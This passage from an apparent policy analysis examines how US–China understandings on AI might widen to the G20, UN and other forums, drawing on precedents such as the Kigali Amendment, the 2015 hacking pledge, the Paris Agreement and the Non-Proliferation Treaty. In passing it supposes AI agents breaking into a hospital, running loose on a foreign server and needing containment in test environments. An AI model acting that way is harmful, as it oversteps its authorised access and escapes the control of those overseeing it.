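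Cihon and colleagues warned, however, that such bodies take a long time to create and are hard to change afterwards. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also dealt with services and intellectual property, but it is a fair warning about putting every AI subject into one negotiation. Cihon and colleagues expected AI to be especially slow because a few states have much larger stakes in it than the rest, and companies know more about it than governments do.

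They also describe a trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it requires of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept most of its obligations weak so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. Every party therefore got a weaker agreement, and the United States later left anyway. The same could happen if drafters weaken an AI agreement to get the United States to sign. One remedy is to split a subject into separate agreements, so that a powerful state can accept some but not all of them.

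When several forums cover the same subject, governments can choose the one that suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries, led by the United States, moved intellectual property talks out of a UN trade body where developing countries were strong, first to another UN agency and then to the WTO. Canada and France tried something similar with the international expert panel on AI that they proposed in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. Forum shopping can also restart stalled negotiations. Campaigners and willing governments moved the landmine issue out of slow UN-sponsored talks and produced a treaty banning the weapons, though the largest military powers did not join.

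The 2020 analysis takes neither side. It recommends monitoring whether the scattered bodies complement or contradict each other, and warns that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Some later scholars were more willing to propose new institutions. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues outlined four, with separate functions such as building scientific consensus and setting standards. Huw Roberts and colleagues responded to such proposals in *Global AI governance* (2024), arguing that competition between states made ambitious new bodies unrealistic and that governments should strengthen the existing ones and coordinate them better.

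Events since then favour the second view for now. Although the Assembly created a Scientific Panel, which performs one of the four functions, the United States has rejected new governance structures in every forum. But a coordinated patchwork still needs a coordinator, and nobody currently has the job of checking that an incident form agreed in one forum matches a definition agreed in another.

### Illustration: consensus among 2, 21 and 193 members

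Suppose each member of a forum independently accepts a text with probability 0.98. The chance that all n members accept it is 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.96 for two members, 0.65 for the 21 members of the G20 and 0.02 for the 193 members of the UN. Each UN member would have to accept with a probability of about 0.998 for the UN to have the same chance as the G20.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is false because states watch what their allies, neighbours and lenders do. EU members usually agree on a common position, and many developing countries coordinate theirs. If the 193 states formed 15 blocs that each decided as one, the chance of unanimity would be 0.74. A text that Washington and Beijing both support would also have a better chance than one that either opposes, because many governments would rather not argue with both.

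A text also changes during a negotiation, because drafters usually soften a passage when a delegation objects. The Assembly adopted both AI resolutions of 2024 without a vote, which would be very unlikely if each had a 2% chance. The large membership weakened those texts but did not block them. The arithmetic is therefore most useful for a text that its sponsors refuse to weaken.

The Assembly can also decide by vote, so it doesn't need every member to agree. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of the members voting yes or no, and important questions need two-thirds. Abstentions don't count. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. The 79 supporters were 58% of those voting yes or no but 41% of the UN's members. Russia wrote the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North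 Korea and Nicaragua. The draft excludes military uses, calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, and opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states. Western governments objected especially to the passages on sharing technology.

The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December. If it adopts the text, Russia will have a resolution that most members did not support in committee and that the opponents do not intend to follow. A vote removes the need for unanimity but, as with the Scientific Panel, cannot make the losing side cooperate.

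The Security Council falls in between, since only its five permanent members can veto a text. If each of the five had the same invented 0.98 probability of letting a text pass, the chance of avoiding a veto would be 0.90. The real chance depends almost entirely on whether the United States, China and Russia have settled the matter beforehand.

### Five smaller groups

The international network of AI testing institutes is the best existing place for technical work, though China is not a member. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with institutes or offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its members have run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. In 2025 Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to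 represent the country in such exchanges. The network could invite the association to one joint test of a published Chinese model without making it a member. That would reveal little about anyone's unreleased models, and it would show whether the two sides can agree on a measurement.

Both countries have attended the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States declined to. In New Delhi in February 2026, both endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about access to AI and its benefits. The series shares a weakness with the G20, because each host sets the agenda and organises the follow-up. Its advantage is that the host can invite companies and researchers as well as governments, and can devote the whole meeting to AI.

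A coalition built on the G7 would include the United States and exclude China. In 2023 the G7's members (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the EU also taking part) wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, written as Biden took office in 2021, had already recommended cooperation among "like-minded democracies", partly because of worries about China's use of AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in AI and offer the technology's benefits to states that join.

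This kind of group could help Washington's allies agree on what they want from the US–China talks. Japan and Britain, for instance, could ask the United States to share with them any warning it sends to Beijing. But Beijing would have little reason to trust rules from a coalition meant to stay ahead of China, just as it has little reason to trust Pax Silica.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host it there. The United States is unlikely to join because it objects to new global bodies. The organisation could still help developing countries that want training, computing power or Chinese models. But it could not limit American developers, and if it issued a second set of incident definitions, it would add to the fragmentation that Cihon and colleagues describe.

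The newest format is a three-way meeting of the United States, China and Russia. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met for about an hour and a half in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the three countries' first such meeting of leaders. Putin said afterwards that they had discussed AI and had all agreed in general "to pay attention to certain areas" of its use, to prevent threats to security. The Russian state agency Prime reported this under a headline that the leaders had agreed on the safe use of AI (*Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ*, 2026), but Putin named no area, rule or follow-up meeting in those remarks.

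AI plays a small part in other accounts of the meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Making history’: Trump, Putin and Xi meet in unprecedented China summit* said the leaders were expected to discuss arms control and the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and found no clear sign of a substantive agreement. Putin's opening remarks, as quoted in Narayan's *‘Russia, China, US can strengthen global stability’*, concern regional conflicts, energy and food. According to Key4biz, the day's clearer statements on AI came from the APEC speeches and from Trump's separate talk with Xi. But Trump told reporters that although he favoured guardrails "at least on a minimum basis", he had not discussed definitions with Xi, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

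Whether Russia should take part depends on the subject. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so its participation matters a great deal for any rule on nuclear command. It would add little to an exchange on testing, because it trains no frontier models and, as Key4biz notes, lacks the industrial capacity of the other two across the AI supply chain. Including Russia would also do political damage in Europe, where officials already feared that the three leaders would settle Ukraine's future without Ukrainians present.

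### Human control of military AI in different forums

The rule that people should control nuclear weapons and military operations has come before more forums than any other part of the US–China agenda. American and Chinese leaders have agreed on versions of it with each other, but neither government voted for the General Assembly's version.

| Date | Forum | What people should control | United States | China |
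|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military-AI summit, The Hague | Military AI, in general terms | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | Military-AI summit, Seoul | Military AI, with "appropriate" human involvement | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Against | Abstained |
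| February 2026 | Military-AI summit, A Coruña | AI-enabled weapons and decisions | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | Its own account mentions only human control of AI in general |

The military-AI summits (REAIM) produce voluntary texts and take place outside the UN. Organisers postponed the third summit, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and held it in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states there endorsed its declaration, compared with about 60 that had endorsed the Seoul text, so the series was losing support before Trump and Xi took up the subject in Shenzhen.

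At the UN, Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command, according to the disarmament newsletter *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from Reaching Critical Will. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima and urges other states to make similar declarations. The Assembly goes further than the two leaders by demanding human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying how they will ensure this and to tell "relevant forums" about them, as far as national security allows.

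The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine states that have nuclear weapons voted for the resolution.

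The wider scope of the Assembly's wording is part of the explanation. Command systems include the sensors that watch for missiles, the software that helps plan a response and the links that carry orders. Suppose an armed force uses AI to sort satellite images for signs of a launch. The Lima sentence places no limits on that system as long as a person decides whether to fire. The Assembly's wording would require the force to show that people also control and oversee the image-sorting system.

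In a commentary for the Singaporean institute RSIS, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani set out the reasons the governments gave. France, Britain and the United States said the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. That is accurate, since the only benefits it mentions are for verifying disarmament and reducing risk. China abstained for similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more risks and said it did not account for differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose.

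Scope alone cannot explain why Britain and France voted against the resolution. The text quotes with approval their existing policy of keeping people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which already covers much more than the final order to fire. They probably opposed the resolution because it would also have made other states the judges of how they applied that policy. A voluntary national statement, or a sentence agreed with one rival, does not give 192 governments an opportunity to ask for details every autumn.

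The American position also changed with the presidency. In November 2024, under Biden, the United States backed a separate resolution on military AI in committee. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists only North Korea and Russia against it. A year later, under Trump, the United States voted against a similar text, whose main practical step was three days of informal talks. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared the text might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The forum and the subject were the same in both years, so the different vote was mainly due to the change of president.

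China is selective too, despite its preference for the UN. It neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 resolution on military AI, but it abstained on the resolutions on nuclear command and autonomous weapons. It had also abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Beijing is more comfortable with the Assembly discussing military AI in general than with texts that affect its own forces, so holding talks at the UN does not guarantee its support for a detailed rule on human control.

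The Shenzhen understanding is wider than the Lima sentence and much less precise. In one interview, quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might leave out most individual strikes. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have yet to say which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

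This vagueness made the understanding easy to accept in private conversation but would make it hard to bring to any other forum. Other states can't endorse the understanding until someone writes it down, and the drafters would then face the questions about scope and verification that divided the Assembly.

The Lima sentence has better prospects. In October 2026 India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). India had abstained on the resolution ten months earlier. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have now accepted at least this narrow rule in their own words: the United States and China in the Lima statement, Britain and France in their policies, and India. Trump's administration would still have to confirm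 the Lima sentence, which Biden agreed to.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states sit in the G20, whose leaders agreed in Bali in 2022 that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons is inadmissible. A sentence on human control over nuclear weapons would therefore fit in a leaders' declaration. Most G20 members have no such weapons, so Russia could repeat its objection that the nuclear powers should talk first. Talks among the Security Council's five permanent members would address that objection but leave out India.

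## How earlier agreements went from two states to many

American and Chinese leaders agreed on a text about refrigerant gases in 2013 and another about commercial hacking in 2015. They won the G20's support for each within three months. Rival states also reached understandings on climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons shortly before treaties on those issues that nearly every state joined. Other attempts began without an understanding between rivals or never expanded beyond two parties. States did not always comply with what they had widely accepted, and compliance was weakest on hacking.

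### Refrigerant gases

On 8 June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the coolants that had replaced ozone-destroying gases but turned out to warm the climate. They agreed to do this through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, while still counting emissions under the UN climate convention. The White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013) gives the full agreement, a single sentence with no dates or amounts. The United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing a similar amendment to the protocol for four years, as had the Pacific island state of Micronesia. India, Brazil and China had resisted the idea, but China changed its position in June 2013.

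Governments had mainly argued about which treaty to use. Under the climate convention's Kyoto Protocol, only rich countries had to cut emissions. Under the Montreal Protocol, every country has duties, but developing countries get more time and a fund pays much of their costs. Opponents of using the Montreal Protocol said that an ozone treaty should not cover gases that do not damage the ozone layer. According to *G20 takes landmark step in fight against climate change*, an account by the environmental group EIA, the G20 settled the argument by placing the phase-down under the Montreal Protocol and keeping the accounting under the climate convention.

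The G20 leaders did this in St Petersburg on 6 September 2013, 90 days after Obama and Xi had agreed. They kept most of the two presidents' wording but added that the phase-down should be based on "the examination of economically viable and technically feasible alternatives", according to the White House's *United States, China, and Leaders of G-20 Countries Announce Historic Progress*. It is unclear who asked for the addition, but it suited governments, such as India's, that feared expensive substitutes. Six guest countries, including Ethiopia and Singapore, also accepted the text.

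On the same day, Obama and Xi called for a contact group, a negotiating group open to every party to the protocol. WRI's *3 Big Takeaways from the New Global Commitment to Phase Down HFCs* described such a group as a required first step towards an amendment. India and several Gulf states delayed the group's creation for two years, although India and Saudi Arabia had accepted the G20 text. The parties set it up in November 2015.

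The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, 40 months after the US–China agreement. By then, other countries had negotiated many changes to the terms. Most rich countries had to start cutting their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2019, while China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states had until 2028, and countries with very hot climates could claim exemptions for some equipment. These concessions slowed the phase-down, but all 197 parties adopted the amendment.

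Compliance looks good so far, though the deepest cuts are still years away. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs. China joined the amendment in 2021, and the US Senate approved it in 2022. Outsiders can check some of what governments report by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that the protocol had already banned, were rising again. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

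### Commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) also lists practical arrangements. Each side would answer the other's requests for help with investigations, ministers would meet twice a year to review the answers, and the two sides would use a hotline to handle disputes about them.

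Beijing also published the principle. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has a clause against states supporting the misappropriation of trade secrets for commercial gain. The hacking pledge was therefore better documented than the 2026 understanding on military AI, which rests on Bessent's account.

Fifty-two days later, on 15–16 November 2015, the G20 leaders took up the pledge in Antalya, Turkey. Obama said the United States had drafted the G20's norms on cyberspace, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. In their communiqué (G20, 2015), the leaders turned the two governments' promise into a rule that "no country" should break. They also dropped the word "knowingly", which makes the rule stricter on paper.

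The same paragraph contains a commitment to privacy in digital communications, which Brazil and Germany had championed at the UN after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The leaders also affirmed that the UN Charter applies to what states do in cyberspace. But they did not adopt the twice-yearly meetings, the help with investigations or the hotline, so the other members accepted the rule without gaining a new way to complain if China or anyone else broke it.

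Hacking did fall around this time. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Lawfare read the company's chart as showing a drop from 60–70 active break-ins a month in 2014 to fewer than ten after autumn 2015. Security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

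However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. The same pressure probably helped produce the agreement, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement achieved. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye also saw only part of the activity, mainly what its customers and investigations revealed.

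In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. C4ISRNET (2018) quotes him as saying that China's behaviour had eroded over the previous year. But the South China Morning Post reported that he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, judged that China was keeping neither its G20 commitment nor similar promises to Australia and Germany. China denied hacking for commercial gain throughout.

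The longer record is worse. Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025) state in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* that cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. The exact multiple deserves some caution, because the US State Department paid for their research and any such count depends partly on how many victims come forward. Still, nothing suggests that the G20 rule stopped the theft. Indonesia, India and Brazil left the subject off the agenda during their G20 presidencies from 2022 to 2024. The bilateral arrangements also faded. The ministers met three times by the end of 2016, and Trump's first administration replaced their meetings with a dialogue that met once, in October 2017.

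The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Beijing may never have meant to stop. Another possible explanation, from Priyandita and Hogeveen, is that the two presidents never clearly separated theft for commercial advantage from spying for national security. FireEye, for example, had seen hackers collect files on navigation software, which could help either an army or a manufacturer. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) argues that such ambiguities make a breach hard to establish.

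### Climate change

Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and planned to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Each country chose its own targets.

The two presidents also agreed on wording for the old dispute over how obligations should differ between rich and poor countries. They added "in light of different national circumstances" to the climate convention's phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". This let China accept obligations without being treated like a rich country, and let the United States say that the old division was no longer fixed. The UN climate conference in Lima used the same wording a month later. The G20 leaders repeated it in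 Antalya in November 2015 and noted that more than 160 parties had already submitted national plans.

The UN conference in Paris adopted the final agreement on 12 December 2015, 13 months after the Beijing announcement. Small island states and their allies won a promise to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C and an article on losses that poor countries can no longer prevent. Neither was in the US–China announcement.

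The Paris Agreement obliges states to submit plans and report on them, but not to meet their targets. Almost all have submitted plans. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In 2024 its emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, well short of its 2014 target for 2025. By then China had almost reached its target of a 20% share of non-fossil energy. Domestic policy and the falling price of solar panels explain much of both China's progress and the American shortfall.

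### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union shared a strong interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from other states. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical draft treaties to the 18-nation disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva. The drafts barred nuclear-armed states from handing over nuclear weapons and other members from acquiring them. The two left the article on inspections blank because they had not settled who would inspect Western Europe.

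In this case, the wider forum had already taken up the subject. Ireland had pushed for such a treaty since the late 1950s, and the UN General Assembly had called for one in 1961. The other members of the committee changed the superpowers' text over the next few months. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons secured the addition of a duty to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith" and stronger promises of access to civilian nuclear technology. They and several American allies also objected to a permanent treaty, so the final text set a term of 25 years, after which the treaty's members would decide whether to extend it.

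The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and states began signing it on 1 July, just over ten months after the identical drafts. It came into force in March 1970. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

Most states that gave up the right to nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many governments also accuse the nuclear powers of neglecting their duty to disarm.

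### Starting without a bargain, and stopping at two

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy, but they did not agree on what it should propose. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear facilities everywhere, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

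Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed the opposite order, banning the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote settled nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb. Private talks beforehand might not have helped either, since the two governments may have wanted incompatible things, although Baruch's failure is usually blamed on the choice of forum.

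The United States and China arrived at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009 with separate national targets and no agreement on how outsiders would check China's. On the last full day, Obama worked out a compromise with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which left the conference only hours to consider it. Several countries, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected to its content or to how it had reached them, and on 19 December the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it.

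Copenhagen was less of a failure than it seemed at the time. More than 100 countries later associated themselves with the accord, and the next conference, in Cancún, adopted most of its content within a year. But five leaders damaged the process by settling a text among themselves and presenting it to nearly 190 other governments at the end of the conference.

American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles show that an agreement can work well without widening. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. Former Soviet republics became involved after the Soviet Union broke up. In October 2007 the United States and Russia invited every other country to take on the same limits, but none did. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it and complaining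 that it did not restrain China.

The United States later pressed China to join talks on long-range weapons as well. China refused because it had a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia had several thousand each. A country that is still catching up gains little from limits that suit two equal rivals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a new member.

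### What the set can show

This section uses these cases because they are well known, and people are more likely to remember agreements that grew than agreements that faded. A fairer test would follow every promise that the United States and China made to each other. In September 2015, for instance, they also promised to speed up talks on an investment treaty, but they never concluded the treaty. That same month they backed a proposal for a protected marine area in Antarctica's Ross Sea, which the international commission responsible for those waters adopted 13 months later. Counting all such promises might make widening look easier or harder than it does here.

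Two rivals also tend to agree when they have to give up little. Chemical companies already had substitutes for many HFCs, and large American producers hoped to sell them. China could condemn commercial hacking without admitting that it did any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted other countries far more than it restricted its two main drafters. The two states may have agreed, and other countries may have joined them, because the problem was relatively easy to solve, so the first agreement may not have caused the wider success.

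In three of the four successes, there was also an existing institution that could take up the text. HFC negotiators had the Montreal Protocol, with its fund and regular meetings. Climate negotiators had the UN convention, and negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had the Geneva committee and the IAEA's inspectors. The hacking pledge had no comparable institution and has the worst record of compliance. But this is only one case against three, and hacking is also the hardest of the four to check.

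The cases support fairly modest conclusions. A rule that restrains two rivals needs both to agree, and a large majority in another forum does not make up for the missing one. When one of the two has been blocking a proposal that other governments already want, as China had on HFCs, an agreement between them can quickly make a wider one possible. The other states usually want changes. They got more time in Kigali, a temperature goal in Paris and a duty to disarm in Geneva. They changed much less in the G20's text on hacking, which also required much less of them in practice.

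### Where AI differs

On AI, the two governments would often make promises on behalf of private companies. Companies make HFCs too, but a government can give each chemical producer a quota and check its sales. Washington still relies mostly on voluntary commitments from its frontier AI developers, and OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach long before any government did. Such promises can fail even when a state is supposed to be in charge, as in the hacking case. FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups equally, since some of those involved in Chinese hacking were contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals.

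Some AI developers want common rules, as some chemical companies did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for international incident reporting. But Anthropic has no safe substitute ready to sell in place of frontier models, so a limit on development would cost it far more than a duty to report incidents.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these earlier talks. HFC-134a, a common coolant, did not change while diplomats negotiated the Kigali amendment. Recent estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a rule that named today's dangerous models could need updating several times in the 40 months that the HFC amendment took. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a gas it already covers without ratifying a new amendment. An AI agreement would need a similar way to update its definitions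 and thresholds, or it would have to avoid technical detail.

The most serious difference from earlier agreements is in checking compliance, although it varies by subject. Nobody can sample the air for a secret training run or count copies of a model as inspectors count missiles. Human control of military AI is probably harder to check than commercial hacking, because victims of hacking can examine their own computers. Victims can check incident alerts in the same way. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital and Beijing finds the traces before Washington calls, Beijing will know that the warning failed, though not whether the developer concealed the incident or missed it. Safety tests before the release of open-weight models are easier still to check in part, since outsiders can repeat a test once the model is public. Repeating the test can show whether a government kept its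 word, although by then it is too late to withdraw the model.

China had to change its position in 2013 and 2015, but the main objector to AI governance at the UN is the United States. An agreement between Trump and Xi would get around that objection only if Trump were also willing to let other governments join. He has promised guardrails for "the two of us", which is closer to the bilateral missile treaties than to the Kigali Amendment or the Paris Agreement.

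### Dates and intervals

The table counts from each two-state text, which makes widening look quicker than it was. Before those texts, governments had spent four years on proposals to control HFCs and more than two decades on international climate talks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came almost seven years after the General Assembly called for one. The hacking pledge reached the G20 sooner than the HFC agreement did, but the pledge never became a treaty.

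| Case | Two-state text | Next forum | Interval | Wider treaty text | Months from two-state text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant gases | 8 June 2013 | G20, St Petersburg, 6 September 2013 | 3 months | Kigali Amendment, 15 October 2016 | 40 | January 2019 |
| Commercial hacking | 25 September 2015 | G20, Antalya, 15–16 November 2015 | Under 2 months | None | – | – |
| Climate change | 12 November 2014 | UN conference, Lima, December 2014 | 1 month | Paris Agreement, 12 December 2015 | 13 | November 2016 |
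| Non-proliferation | 24 August 1967 | 18-nation committee, Geneva, the same day | None | Open for signature, 1 July 1968 | 10 | March 1970 |
| Baruch Plan | None on the substance | UN commission, 14 June 1946 | – | None | – | – |
| Copenhagen | None on joint terms | UN conference, December 2009 | – | None; the conference "took note" of an accord | – | – |
| INF missiles | 8 December 1987 | UN General Assembly, October 2007 | Almost 20 years | None | – | Between the original parties only, June 1988 |

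## When widening the AI talks becomes useful

Earlier agreements show that other states can join quickly once two rivals have agreed on a text, but the United States and China have agreed on very little in writing about AI that others could join. Some experts therefore want the two countries to build trust before admitting others. Other governments want a say now, while the rules are still undecided. China speaks as if the two countries can build trust and include other governments at the same time, while the Trump administration rejects global rules, now or later.

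### Building trust between the two first

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary from July, makes the fullest case for waiting to widen the talks. It proposes that specialists from American and Chinese government agencies meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks: help with cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure.

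Neither side would give anything up in return. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this "parallel" action. If American officials showed how they keep an agent inside a test environment, Chinese officials could copy the method without promising anything. The exchange is hard to wreck because neither side can accuse the other of breaking a promise. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons as a model. They think that each government already wanted people to control nuclear decisions, and that the two negotiated only when and where to say so.

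They would keep chip exports and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They would not press China to restrict open-source models, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. Red lines and limits on releases could come later, once the two sides trust each other a little. The exchange might eventually grow into a network of specialists from several countries, like the existing network of AI testing institutes, but it should stay "rigidly non-regulatory".

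Other experts had similarly modest aims at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Chris McGuire and Paul Triolo are more ambitious. McGuire wants agreements that would modestly constrain AI in both countries, and Triolo wants red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

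The trust-first plan requires a minimum level of trust between the two rivals, but nobody has said how to recognise it. The rivals can always find a reason to wait another year, and other countries stay exposed in the meantime. The plan suits talks on testing methods, because officials would have to reveal weaknesses in their own models. It suits warnings less well, because the United States can warn Australia about a stray AI agent without trusting China.

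Widening could also begin with people who don't represent governments. After the Geneva meeting, Xu and Sun argued in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024) that unofficial talks, where most participants had come from foreign policy and the military, should include more scientists and companies. They feared that ordinary diplomacy would be too slow for AI. But unofficial talks can't commit a government, and Chan said at the October event that approval from the top in Beijing matters a lot.

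### Bringing other states in now

Governments that want a say now argue that they share the risks and haven't consented to rules written without them. Developing countries made this case at the UN in September. Canada signalled before the Chapel Hill meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). These governments also have a practical reason to hurry, because a draft is easier to change before two large powers have committed to it.

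One reply is that there isn't much to widen yet. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites a Reuters report from mid-November that the incident channel was not yet operational and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Adding nineteen delegations would bring in more opinions on what counts as an incident without producing any more warnings. A wide negotiation at this stage could easily produce a text as undemanding as the Carolina Principles.

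How much other states' consent matters depends on what the two governments are deciding. They can phone each other without anyone's permission, but they would need France's agreement before they could expect Mistral to hold back a model. Australians could fairly object if the two governments agreed to keep quiet about an AI agent loose on an Australian server. Other states therefore have a good claim to see and comment on a rule before it affects them, though this doesn't require giving them a seat at every meeting from the start.

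### Running two tracks together

Chinese officials talk about the two-state dialogue and wider governance as if both can proceed at the same time. On 16 November, while Beijing was preparing for Xi's meeting with Trump, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" that all parties should govern together, Tseng reports. The best argument for this approach is that the two tracks serve different purposes. Two states can use a direct line to send a warning within hours, while UN meetings can build support and expertise over years. Either track can also continue if the other stalls.

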